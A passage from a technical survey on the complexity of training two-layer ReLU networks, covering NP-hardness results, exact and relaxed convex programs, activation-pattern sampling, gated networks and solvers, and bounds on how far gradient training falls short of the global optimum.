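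These proofs need data whose dimension grows with the size of the problem. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, remove that requirement. They prove NP-hardness for inputs with two features, and therefore for every fixed d ≥ 2, since one can pad the inputs with zeros. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into training data. The puzzle gives a list of clauses with three variables each, and asks for a choice of true and false that makes exactly one variable in every clause true. The training points force the network to build raised strips, which Froese and Hertrich call levees. A horizontal levee, for example, is

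max(0, x₂ + 2) − max(0, x₂ + 1) − max(0, x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 2),

which is 1 for x₂ between −1 and 1 and falls to 0 on either side. Each levee uses up four units and can fit its points only at one of a few angles. The angles encode the choices in the puzzle, and a network with the permitted number of units fits all the data exactly only if the puzzle has a solution.

Training is probably harder still with two outputs. Froese and Hertrich cite a proof by Bertschinger and colleagues that training a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs is complete for the class ∃R, which means it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Such problems probably lie outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With one output, finding the best weights is a convex problem once each unit's activation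 pattern and the sign of its output weight are fixed. With two outputs, fixing these still leaves products of first- and second-layer weights that no rescaling removes.

These results all concern the worst case, so they do not show that training on ordinary data is hard. Froese and Hertrich note that assumptions about the data distribution can often get around such results.

### Why a polynomial-time program does not contradict them

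For n points in a plane and units with a constant term, there are at most n² − n + 2 activation patterns, and a solver can find the global optimum of the full convex program in polynomial time. Froese and Hertrich prove that training on points in a plane is nevertheless NP-hard. They explain that the two results are compatible because the convex program minimises an objective with weight decay and may need as many hidden units as there are training points. Their theorem concerns networks with fewer units than points. With at least n units and no weight decay, a perfect fit always exists, so the problem is trivial.

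The difference in width matters more than the difference in penalty. A weak enough penalty changes the objective so little that the optimum would still show whether a perfect fit exists, so narrow networks are just as hard to train with such a penalty as without one. The convex program avoids this difficulty by allowing as many units as the solution needs.

Wide networks with weight decay are also hard to train once the dimension can grow. Pilanci and Ergen write that the exponential dependence on d cannot be improved unless P = NP, but they cite a result about a network with only two hidden units. The dual gives a more direct argument. A network whose weights are all zero has residuals equal to the targets y, so it is globally optimal exactly when

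|y·max(0, Xu)| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

An algorithm that always found the global optimum of a wide network would therefore decide whether this inequality holds. Running it with different values of β would give the largest value of the left-hand side. Finding that value is the search for the best hidden unit, which Bach described as NP-hard. The heavy computation at high rank thus comes from the training problem itself, and a different formulation won't remove it for all data.

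Arora and colleagues' classic exact method for narrow networks tries every combination of activation patterns and output signs for the m units and solves a convex problem for each. This takes on the order of 2^m n^{dm} steps, times a polynomial factor. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023) extend such guarantees to some deeper networks, with an algorithm that trains any constant-size ReLU network in polynomial time if every hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. They also show how to replace any other constant-size architecture with one their algorithm can train, which has the same depth and can represent at least the same functions. However, the number of inputs must be constant as well as the number of hidden units, and the degree of the polynomial depends on the network's size, so the result doesn't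 make networks with hundreds of units tractable.

Accepting a nearly optimal network improves the running time in theory. For weight vectors of length at most 1, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the lowest average squared error in time 2^{O(m⁵/ε²)}, multiplied by a polynomial in n and d. The dimension is no longer in the exponent, but m⁵/ε² is still ten million with m = 10 units and ε = 0.1.

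### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not determine how much longer an algorithm must take. Researchers have derived sharper bounds by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables takes at least 2^{cN} steps, for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause gives three alternatives and at least one must hold.

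Froese and Hertrich used the ETH to show that for networks with four units, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, even when a perfect fit exists. Froese and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion for a single unit. Goel and colleagues used a stronger assumption, Gap-ETH, under which subexponential algorithms cannot even distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed fraction of the clauses. They showed that for two or more units, the running time must then be exponential in 1/ε when a perfect fit exists.

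In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ETH. According to Lance Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm decides satisfiability for clauses of any fixed length in time

2^{O(N log log N / √log N)},

times a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of N. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input.

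Gap-ETH fails too, since an algorithm that decides satisfiability can also make the easier distinction. To show that training a single ReLU requires time exponential in 1/ε², Goel and colleagues assumed that finding a dense group of κ vertices in a graph takes exponential time, even approximately and even when each vertex has only a few neighbours. This third assumption also fails. In such a graph the number of edges is proportional to the number of vertices, so a circuit of proportional size can count the chosen vertices and the edges between them. This turns the question into a 3-SAT problem with proportionally many variables, which the new algorithms solve in subexponential time.

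All these lower bounds on training time are now unsupported, but that doesn't make them false, as Computational Complexity notes of the ETH's consequences in general. Brand and colleagues' claim that their algorithm is essentially optimal for a single unit relied on the same kind of bound. The NP-hardness results still hold because they assume only P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

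The new algorithm also does not imply a faster way to train networks. It is fast relative to the number of Boolean variables, but translating other problems into 3-SAT often adds many variables. Fortnow gives Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem as examples where the algorithm offers nothing new. A straightforward translation of network training would need variables for every training point and for every binary digit of the weights. For low-rank data, solving the full convex program already takes only polynomial time in n, so a method that is only subexponential in n would be slower.

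The algorithm has no practical use even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### A convex program without patterns

A convex program can be hard for reasons other than the number of patterns. In *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024) derive an exact convex program that has no patterns and whose size does not depend on the number of hidden units.

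For each hidden unit, they split Xu into a positive part a = max(0, Xu) and a negative part b = max(0, −Xu), and stack a, b, the first-layer weights and the second-layer weights into a vector s. The unknown in their program is the matrix Λ = Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ, which contains the products of all pairs of entries of s, summed over the hidden units. The network's outputs are sums of products of a with the second-layer weights, and weight decay is a sum of squares, so both are linear in Λ. The conditions that Xu = a − b, and that a and b are never both positive at the same training point, can also be written as linear conditions on Λ.

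The remaining condition is that a and b have no negative entries, so the part of Λ that involves them must be a sum of products qqᵀ in which every vector q is non-negative. Such matrices are called completely positive, and they form a convex set because adding two of them gives another. The resulting program is convex and, for wide enough networks, has the same optimal value as the training problem, but optimising over completely positive matrices is NP-hard in general. Its compact description avoids the excessive number of simple constraints in the full convex program, but includes a constraint that no known algorithm handles efficiently.

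Prakhya and colleagues therefore relax the constraint, requiring only that Λ be positive semidefinite (zᵀΛz ≥ 0 for every vector z) and that the entries involving a and b be non-negative. Every completely positive matrix meets these conditions, but so do some others. The result is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Because it minimises over a larger set, its optimal value is a lower bound on the training objective.

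The bound's tightness was measured against the best of five SGD runs on a network with 300 hidden units. On 60 points arranged in spirals, with three classes, the bound was 16.24 at the stronger of two penalties and SGD reached 16.59, so the bound was about 98% of the SGD value. At a penalty a tenth as strong, the values were 11.66 and 15.16, or 77%. On random data sets of 25 points, the ratio at the weaker penalty averaged 81%.

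The true optimum lies between the relaxation's value and SGD's objective, so a low ratio can mean that the relaxation is loose or that SGD stopped too early. Prakhya and colleagues add that 300 units may be too few, since their bound on the critical width grows with the square of n. But for a network with c outputs, the Carathéodory argument from the derivation gives a critical width of at most nc + 1, which is 181 for the spirals and 126 for the random data, so the networks were wide enough. At the weaker penalty on the spirals, the relaxation shows only that SGD's objective is at most 30% above the optimum.

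The matrix Λ has (c + d + 2n)² entries. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 features, that is 4.1 million entries, whereas the same data allow about 10⁴⁰ activation patterns. Solving the relaxation still took 18 hours at one penalty strength and 43 hours at the other. For all of CIFAR-10, the matrix would have about 10 billion entries, roughly 2,600 times as many. The network's weights must then be extracted from the solution, which is another non-convex problem. Prakhya and colleagues use a heuristic that is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

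## What convex solvers compute in practice

When the full convex program is too large to solve, researchers solve a smaller or looser one that leaves out the cone constraints, most of the activation patterns, or both. The solver then finds a global optimum of the modified program, not necessarily of the full one.

### Sampling activation patterns

To build the sampled convex program, the solver draws p random vectors with independent standard normal entries. For each vector g, it records which training points x satisfy x·g ≥ 0, which gives one activation pattern. It then removes duplicates and solves the convex program with blocks for only the remaining patterns. For 100 points with ten features and 1,000 distinct sampled patterns, the program has 20,000 variables, compared with 76 trillion if every pattern were included.

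The solver finds the global optimum of the sampled problem, and the usual map from blocks to hidden units turns it into a network with the same objective value. Leaving out a pattern is the same as setting its blocks to zero, which can only raise the minimum, so the sampled optimum is an upper bound on the original optimum. It provides no lower bound, because the dual of the sampled program contains constraints only for the sampled patterns.

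In the two-point example from the derivation, sampling only the activation pattern that is on at x = 1 raises the optimum from 0.29 to 0.695. A solver will still correctly report a duality gap of zero for that smaller problem. Checking the full dual's constraint for every possible unit would reveal the error, but in high dimensions this check is the same NP-hard search that sampling was meant to avoid.

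Mishkin and colleagues proved that a sampled program keeps the original optimum if the sample contains every pattern of some optimal network. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) cites their theorem for the claim that this holds "under mild conditions", but the condition is hard to meet by random sampling. The probability that a random vector produces a given pattern is the share of all directions that lie in the pattern's cone. For 100 points with ten features, the average share is less than one in a trillion, and an optimal network may use up to 100 patterns. A few thousand draws will miss most of these patterns unless their cones are unusually wide.

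Some patterns have cones with less than full dimension, so random draws never find them. Mishkin and colleagues show that these patterns aren't needed, because every such cone lies inside a full-dimensional cone whose pattern can be used instead.

One can also include all the patterns of an already trained network in the sample, which ensures that the program's optimum is no higher than that network's objective. Yin and Lesage-Landry rely on the same idea for their Lipschitz penalty. Another option is to restrict the network. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that far fewer patterns are possible if most first-layer weights are zero. With 100 points and ten features, units that each use only two features have at most 45 × 200 = 9,000 patterns, few enough to list. Including them all makes the result exact, but only for the restricted network.

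### How close the sampled optimum comes

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, ask whether one more pattern would help. Choose two small probabilities, ψ and ξ. If the number of sampled patterns is at least the smaller of

(n + 1)/(ψξ) − 1 and (2/ξ)(n + 1 − log ψ),

then, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chance that another random pattern lowers the optimal value is at most ψ. For 100 training points and ψ = ξ = 0.1, about 2,070 patterns are enough, whatever the number of features.

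Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this bound does not limit the distance to the full optimum. With ten features, a tenth of the 3.8 trillion patterns could each still lower the objective by any amount. Bai and colleagues suggest applying the bound repeatedly to cover more patterns, but the failure probabilities add up, so at ψ = 0.1 the guarantee is lost after ten extra patterns.

They also tested sampling on 40 random points in a plane, with between 4 and 2,048 patterns and 15 repetitions of each setting. The training loss hardly fell beyond 128 patterns. They compare 128 with an upper bound of 11,239 possible patterns, but the exact formula gives at most 1,562 with a constant term and 80 without one. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well sampling works on data for which it is unavoidable.

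Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, do bound the distance to the full optimum, for random data. They assume that the entries of X are independent standard normal numbers, that the ratio c = n/d is fixed and at least 1, and that d is sufficiently large. The number of sampled patterns must be at least half the larger of m* and 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. With high probability, the sampled optimum is then at most

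2√20 (√c + 1)(2 + 200c √(c log 2n))

times the true one. In terms of n alone this is O(√log n), and solving the sampled program takes time polynomial in n and d.

The √log factor is small (2.8 for a thousand points and 3.8 for a million), but the constants make the guarantee loose. For n = d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 7,400 patterns and guarantees an objective within a factor of about 9,900 of the optimum. With 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the factor is about 740,000. The sampled program can always reach an objective of ½‖y‖² by setting every block to zero, so a factor of 9,900 adds information only if the true optimum is below about 1/9,900 of that value. This can happen when weight decay is very weak, since the optimum then approaches zero.

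Sampling seems to work much better than this in practice. For 300 points with ten features, Kim and Pilanci report that about 30 patterns optimise the objective well, although they estimate that the full program has some 30¹⁰ variables. But nobody can solve a program that large to measure the remaining gap.

A different way of drawing patterns might reduce the number required. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks*, pick d − 1 training points at random and use the vector perpendicular to all of them. The idea comes from a theorem that optimal units have this form when the penalty on the weights is an ℓ1 norm instead of weight decay. Finding this vector takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so they first compress the data with a random projection.

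Wang, Kim and colleagues analyze the two-dimensional case, where n random points divide the circle of directions into 2n cones, one for each pattern. The narrowest cone covers a share of order 1/n², so normal random vectors need on the order of n² draws to find every pattern. The perpendicular vectors hit every pattern with equal probability, 1/(2n). The paper concludes that on the order of n draws suffices, but collecting 2n equally likely items takes about 2n log(2n) draws. In two dimensions one could also list the 2n patterns directly. The paper leaves the analysis of higher dimensions, where sampling matters, to future work. Its evidence for a benefit there comes from experiments that compare accuracy, not distance to the optimum.

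### Gated ReLU networks

Even with few patterns, the cone constraints slow a solver down. Fast first-order methods would have to project each block back into its cone after every step, and each projection is a small optimisation problem of its own. Mishkin and colleagues therefore drop the constraints. The difference vᵢ − wᵢ can then be any vector zᵢ, and the program becomes a plain group lasso:

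minimise ½ ‖Σᵢ D_iXzᵢ − y‖² + β Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖.

This is the exact convex form of a gated ReLU network. Each unit has a gate vector gᵢ and outputs x·uᵢ when x·gᵢ ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. The gate vectors are fixed, so training cannot change the activation patterns.

With the same patterns, the gated optimum is never higher than the ReLU optimum, because the gated program minimizes the same objective with fewer constraints. If the gated program includes all the patterns, its optimum is a lower bound on the original training objective. Sampling patterns can raise the optimum and dropping the constraints can lower it, so the optimum of a sampled gated program can be higher or lower than the original optimum.

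### From a gated network back to a ReLU network

Cone decomposition converts the gated solution into a ReLU network. For each non-zero zᵢ, it looks for two vectors vᵢ and wᵢ in the cone Kᵢ with vᵢ − wᵢ = zᵢ. These become two hidden units with output weights of opposite sign. The predictions on the training points stay the same, but the penalty rises from β‖zᵢ‖ to β(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖).

An example by Mishkin and colleagues shows how large the increase can be. Take two training points, (1, a) and (−1, a), with a small positive a. A unit that is active at both points must have weights within a narrow cone around the vertical axis. The vector z = (2, 0) lies outside this cone, but it can be written as v − w with both v and w inside. The shortest such pair is v = (1, 1/a) and w = (−1, 1/a). With a = 0.1, their lengths add up to 20.1, while z has length 2. The ratio grows without limit as a approaches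 zero.

Having many more points than features has a similar effect, because each added point can cut a cone in two. A hundred points in a plane create 200 cones averaging 1.8 degrees wide. Within a cone of that width, representing a vector at right angles to the axis multiplies the length by about 64.

Mishkin and colleagues prove that the best decomposition multiplies the length by at most 1 + 2κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of some subset of the training points. In their example κ is 10, so the bound is 21, about twice the actual factor of 10. They also state that the factor is at most 2 whenever the training points are linearly independent, but the example contradicts this, since its two points are linearly independent. The proof works if the points are orthogonal.

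Without weight decay, the objective does not penalize the longer vectors. Mishkin and colleagues show that, with a suitable set of patterns, the gated and ReLU optima are then equal and decomposition gives a globally optimal ReLU network. With weight decay, decomposition gives an approximation whose error bound is proportional to β. *Fixing the NTK* (2023) describes the decomposed vectors as a solution to the exact ReLU model. They do define a valid ReLU network, but it need not be close to the optimum.

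The increase is large on real data. Mishkin and colleagues decomposed gated solutions for 28 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small data sets. The total length of the blocks grew by a factor of between about 6, on sonar data with 60 features and about 200 examples, and 196, on mammography data with five features and nearly 1,000 examples. At the penalty strength they used, 0.01, decomposition raised the penalty on the mammography data from 0.41 to 81, while solving the sampled ReLU program directly gave 0.37. Despite these differences in the penalty, test accuracy barely changed.

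Kim and Pilanci's factor of 9,900 has the same source. They first compare the sampled gated program with the full one, which contributes a factor of about 18 at n = d = 1,000. Reimposing the cone constraints multiplies this by about 550 and introduces the √log n.

### The solvers

For the gated program, Mishkin and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method, R-FISTA. Each iteration takes a gradient step of size η on the squared loss, then shrinks each block by the explicit group lasso formula, with ηβ in place of β, which sets weak blocks exactly to zero. The next gradient step starts from a point further along the direction of the last move. This momentum, together with the exact treatment of the penalty, reduces the iterations needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε² for a simple subgradient method to order 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 takes 100 iterations instead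 of 100 million. R-FISTA sets the step size by a line search and resets the momentum when it points the wrong way. It always starts from zero, so only the sampled patterns differ between runs.

To solve the ReLU program directly, Mishkin and colleagues add the cone constraints back through an augmented Lagrangian. The method lets a block leave its cone but penalises the violation, using a multiplier for each constraint and a quadratic term of strength δ. In each round, R-FISTA minimises this combined objective, and the method then raises the multipliers of the violated constraints. If δ is too small, the blocks take very many rounds to return to their cones, and if it is too large, each round's problem becomes hard to solve. Badly chosen fixed values made the method fail on about 40% of test problems, so Mishkin and colleagues adjust δ at the start until the total violation falls within a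 set range. The final blocks may still violate their constraints slightly.

Bai and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps separate copies of the variables for the data fit, the group penalty and the cone constraints. Multipliers gradually bring the copies into agreement. With squared loss, every update has an explicit formula. The update that takes the most computation solves a linear system with 2dp unknowns, but the matrix never changes, so the method factorises it once and reuses the result, whereas an interior-point solver has to solve a new system at each iteration. The size of the matrix still limits the number of patterns. With 784 pixels (d) and 24 patterns (p), it has 1.4 billion entries.

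Bai and colleagues compared ADMM with SGD and with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver. They trained networks to distinguish handwritten 2s from 8s in MNIST and pullovers from bags in Fashion-MNIST, with about 12,000 training images for each task. The table gives averages over five runs with squared loss.

| Data and patterns | Method | Seconds | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 pixels, 24 patterns | SGD | 74 | 422 |
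| | ADMM, 10 iterations | 802 | 223 |
| | Interior-point | 14,879 | 1.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 784 pixels, 18 patterns | SGD | 74 | 540 |
| | ADMM, 30 iterations | 424 | 119 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 196 pixels, 18 patterns | SGD | 25 | 677 |
| | ADMM, 30 iterations | 11 | 420 |

ADMM converges to the global optimum of the sampled program if it runs long enough. After ten iterations on MNIST, its loss was still nearly 200 times the interior-point solver's. ADMM is faster in the table because it was stopped early, and the same is true of SGD, which ran for less than a tenth of ADMM's time on MNIST. Bai and colleagues' sampling bound also does not apply to these runs, because it requires at least as many patterns as training points and the runs used far fewer.

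R-FISTA avoids the large matrix and can use more patterns. Mishkin and colleagues used it to train gated networks on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 units for MNIST and 4,000 for CIFAR-10, on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The 4,000 patterns were a tiny fraction of those that CIFAR-10 allows.

### Timing against Adam and SGD

The broadest speed comparison, also by Mishkin and colleagues, covers 438 training problems, made from 73 UCI data sets of 150 to 50,000 examples with six penalty strengths each. On each problem, Adam and SGD ran with seven step sizes, from 0.001 to 10, and three random seeds, and only the best run counted. Both used batches of a tenth of the data and halved the step size every 100 passes. The ReLU networks had as many hidden units as the convex solution had non-zero blocks, so they could always match that solution and might beat it.

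In the main figure, a method has solved a problem once

(F − F*)/F* ≤ 1,

where F is its training objective and F* is the lowest objective that any of the methods found. An objective twice as high as the best one therefore counts as a success. By this standard, R-FISTA solved half of the gated problems about 100 times faster than Adam and SGD. On the ReLU problems, the augmented Lagrangian method was faster than Adam and SGD and solved 25% more problems than the better of the two. MOSEK often ran out of memory, even with 32 gigabytes.

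The hundredfold speed-up therefore applies to gated networks. In that comparison, Adam and SGD trained the two layers of a gated network, while R-FISTA solved the equivalent group lasso. The result for ReLU networks, which people usually train, is more modest. However, the timings favour Adam and SGD by leaving out the time spent searching over step sizes.

The appendix repeats the comparison with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1. Tightening the threshold to 0.5 helps the convex solvers relative to Adam and SGD. At 0.1, where an objective must be within 10% of the best, every method solves fewer problems except MOSEK on the gated program, because MOSEK is slow but very accurate. The order of R-FISTA, the augmented Lagrangian method, Adam and SGD stays the same, so their ranking does not depend on the loose threshold in the main figure.

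These thresholds measure the distance to F*, the best objective value found, rather than to the true global optimum. For the ReLU problems, there is no dual bound on the gap between the two. A relative threshold can also exaggerate small differences. When weight decay is weak, the best objective may be close to zero, so a network that reaches 0.003 fails even the loosest test if another method reached 0.001.

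## How far gradient training falls short of the global optimum

A convex solver finds the best network for a chosen set of activation patterns. In gradient training, the units' patterns change as their weights change, but wherever training converges, the network is optimal for the patterns it has ended up with. Its gap to the global optimum therefore depends on the patterns it lacks.

### Where gradient training can stop

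A function has no gradient at a kink, so stationarity there needs a more general definition. Clarke's definition uses the limits of the gradients at nearby points as those points approach the kink. The kink is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of these limits is zero. For |t| at t = 0, the limits are −1 and 1, and their average is zero. The same holds for −|t|, which has a maximum at t = 0. Every local minimum is Clarke stationary, but a Clarke stationary point may also be a saddle or a maximum.

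Wang and colleagues prove that every Clarke stationary point of the training objective is a global optimum of the convex program restricted to the activation patterns of the network's units. The optimality gap at such a point is therefore the optimal value of the restricted program minus that of the full program.

The reason is visible in the derivatives. Let r = y − f be the residuals, and take a non-zero unit with weights u and α and pattern D that is not exactly zero at any training point. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and α to zero gives

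α XᵀDr = βu and r·max(0, Xu) = βα.

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by α makes their left-hand sides equal, so ‖u‖ = |α|. The first equation then gives ‖XᵀDr‖ = β. For any other unit v of length at most 1 with the same pattern,

|r·DXv| ≤ ‖XᵀDr‖ ‖v‖ ≤ β,

which is the dual constraint for v. A stationary network therefore satisfies the dual constraints for all the patterns it uses, and can violate them only for patterns it lacks. For units that are exactly zero at some training point, Wang and colleagues add a third state to the patterns besides on and off, and the restricted program keeps the unit at zero there. Ergen and Pilanci extend the theorem to leaky ReLU and absolute-value units.

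On the two-point data from the derivation, with β = 0.1, stationary networks can have only four objective values:

| Patterns in the network | Objective |
|---|---|
| Units on at x = −1 and units on at x = 1 | 0.29 |
| Units on at x = 1 only | 0.695 |
| Units on at x = −1 only | 2.095 |
| None, all weights zero | 2.5 |

With small steps, gradient training of a network with two units and positive output weights stops at an objective value of 0.695 if both units start on the side of x = 1, and at 2.095 if both start on the other side. It reaches the global optimum if one unit starts on each side. The all-zero network is a stationary point for any data set, but in this example it is a saddle point.

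The converse of the theorem is false, because the optimum of a restricted program is not always a stationary point of the training objective. The cone constraints may hold a unit at the edge of its cone even when the objective is lower on the other side. Gradient training can move the unit across that edge, which gives it a new pattern.

Whether gradient training reaches a stationary point depends on the step sizes. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the limit points of SGD are almost surely Clarke stationary. However, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) cites a result that certain SGD methods, including Adam, do not converge to any point unless the step sizes shrink to zero. Mishkin and colleagues write that existing methods rarely certify that they have reached a stationary point of any kind.

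### Bounding the gap without knowing the optimum

Pilanci and Ergen point out that the dual problem can bound the suboptimality of any network, including one trained by gradient descent. The network's residual vector r is the natural choice for the dual variable λ, because the two are equal at the global optimum. Elsewhere r usually violates some constraint. Let M be the largest value of |r·max(0, Xu)| over all units u of length at most 1. If M exceeds β, multiplying r by β/M makes it satisfy every constraint, and the dual objective at the rescaled r is then a lower bound on the global minimum.

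The network that stops at 0.695 has residuals (1, 0.1), so M is 1, ten times the limit. Scaling by 0.1 gives λ = (0.1, 0.01) and the bound

λ·y − ½‖λ‖² = 0.12 − 0.00505 ≈ 0.115.

No network of any width can therefore have an objective below 0.115, so this network's objective is at most 0.58 above the optimum. The true gap is 0.405. For the network at 2.095, the residuals are (0.1, 2), the scaling factor is 0.05 and the lower bound is about 0.20. Rescaling is the simplest way to satisfy the constraints, but the best choice of λ, (0.1, 0.1), gives a lower bound of 0.29 in both cases.

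For a stationary network, M also bounds the relative gap. Multiplying each unit's second stationarity equation by α and adding up the results shows that r·f equals the weight-decay penalty, so the training objective F can be written as

F = r·y − ½‖r‖².

This is the dual objective at the unscaled residuals. Scaling r by a factor s ≤ 1 multiplies the first term by s and the second by s², so the dual bound is at least sF. With s = β/M, the training objective F is at most M/β times the optimum. For example, if the best missing unit exceeds the limit β by 5%, the objective is at most 5% above the optimum.

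M is hard to compute in high dimensions, where finding the best unit is NP-hard. A heuristic search may miss the best unit and underestimate M, and the resulting "bound" may then lie above the optimum. Such a search can prove that a network is not optimal by finding a violated constraint, but it can't certify that a network is close to optimal.

An overestimate of M still gives a valid lower bound. The simplest is ‖r‖ times the largest singular value of X, which any numerical library can compute. For the network at 0.695, it gives M ≤ 1.42 instead of 1, and the bound falls from 0.115 to 0.082. On larger data sets, this estimate can be far too high to be useful. Prakhya and colleagues' semidefinite relaxation gives a better lower bound but takes much more computation.

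### A polynomial-time test for global optimality

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a polynomial-time algorithm for checking whether a network is a global minimum. The algorithm first merges units that share both an activation pattern and an output sign, then converts the network into a point of the full convex program. For each block of the program, it searches for non-negative multipliers that satisfy the optimality conditions. If it finds them for every block, the network is globally optimal.

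The test takes time polynomial in the number of training points n only when the rank of the data is fixed, because it has to cover every possible pattern and not just those in the network. For 100 points with ten features, covering every pattern takes about 760 trillion multipliers. The test is still easier than solving the full program because the network fixes the residuals, which lets a computer check the conditions for each pattern separately.

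The test compares a network with networks of every width. A single-unit network at 0.695 fails it on the two-point data, even though no other single-unit network does better. Failure therefore shows that a network is suboptimal for its width only if that width is at least m*. The conditions are also exact equations and inequalities, which a network trained for a finite time will almost never satisfy. A dual bound is then more informative because it gives the largest possible gap between the network and the global optimum.

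### How width changes the landscape

In the two-point example, suppose m units start with positive output weights and each is equally likely to start on either side. Training misses the optimum only if all of them start on the same side, which has probability 2^{1−m}. This probability is 50% for two units and about 0.2% for ten. Adding units makes the network more likely to have the patterns it needs, much as Bengio and colleagues conjectured.

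Wang and colleagues prove a general result about the shape of the objective. If m ≥ n + 1 + m*, a path leads from any network to a global optimum without the objective ever rising. They construct it in three stages:

1. Rescale the units so that their two layers are balanced, which can only lower the penalty.
2. Use Carathéodory's theorem to move the whole output onto at most n + 1 units, with no change in the objective. At least m* units now have zero weights.
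3. Build an optimal network in these free units. Multiply its weights by √t and those of the old units by √(1 − t), and let t go from 0 to 1.

In the last stage, both the predictions and the penalty are weighted averages of their old and optimal values. The objective is therefore a convex function of t with its minimum at t = 1, so it can't increase as t approaches 1.

The theorem therefore rules out spurious valleys at this width, since a spurious valley is a region from which no such path leads to a global optimum. According to earlier results that Wang and colleagues cite, n units are enough without weight decay. With weight decay, the guarantee for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images requires more than 50,000 hidden units, and possibly about 100,000.

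Even when such a path exists, gradient training may not follow it. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that a wide enough network has no spurious local minima, but later they say only that all *strict* local minima are global. This weaker claim allows non-strict local minima that are not global, and the two-point data gives an example. The theorem requires n + 1 + m* = 5 units there, so a network with ten is wide enough. If all ten are on at x = 1, no small change can turn one of them on at x = −1, so the network is at a local minimum with objective 0.695. The way out begins with a flat path, like the one in the earlier two-unit example, and gradient descent doesn't follow it.

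*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) shows that width also changes the set of optimal networks. At the critical width m* there are finitely many optimal networks. One more unit creates a continuum of optima, and with n + 1 units or more all the optima form a single connected set. On the two-point data, a two-unit network has two isolated optima, which differ only in the order of the units. With a third unit, one can exchange the two units by gradually moving either one's weights into the free position. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) considers networks that are not optimal. For a constrained class of shallow networks, it bounds how far the expected loss must rise on a path between any two networks whose loss is below a given level. Like the theorem on valleys,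 this result involves no training algorithm.

Proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum exist for very wide networks, in two limits. In the kernel limit, the initial weights are so large that the units barely move. Their activation patterns stay almost fixed and the network is nearly linear in its weights, which makes training nearly convex. But the units learn few useful features, and Wang and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that this limit doesn't fully explain the success of neural networks. The limit also fits poorly with weight decay, which heavily penalizes weights that stay near their large initial values.

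An ICLR Blogposts article gives an example with 1,000 ReLU units and four training points on a line. Gradient descent started from large weights and soon reached a very low loss with almost no changes in activation pattern, but training then became too slow to reach a stationary point. The convex optimum fits the same points with a single unit and gives a completely different function.

The mean-field limit replaces the list of units with a distribution over all possible weights, which training gradually shifts. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if the initial units cover all directions and training converges, it converges to a global optimum. Intuitively, covering all directions means that no pattern is missing at the start. The theorem does not give the number of units a finite network needs.

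### Local minima that remain

Safran and Shamir (2018) showed that bad local minima also occur on well-behaved data. Their inputs were Gaussian, and a ReLU network with 6 to 20 orthogonal units generated the targets. They trained a network with the same number of units. All output weights were fixed at 1, and there was no weight decay. The trained network could fit the targets perfectly, but they gave a computer-assisted proof that local minima with positive loss also exist. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one of these minima, and did so more often as the networks grew. Adding one or two units to the trained network made this much rarer.

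This is consistent with the theorems on width, because Safran and Shamir minimise the expected loss over the whole Gaussian distribution. That is equivalent to having infinitely many training points, so no finite network has more units than points. Their experiments also suggest that a network may need far fewer extra units in practice than the theorems require.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, September 2026) studies classification with one-dimensional inputs and labels of 1 and −1, and gives exact gaps for a small example. The problem is to find the network with the smallest weights among those whose output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 at every training point, which is the limit of very weak weight decay. For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels 1, −1, 1 and −1, and no penalty on the units' constant terms, the minimum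 of half the sum of squared weights is 6. Some four-unit networks are stationary points of this constrained problem at values of 7 and 11, 17% and 83% above the optimum.

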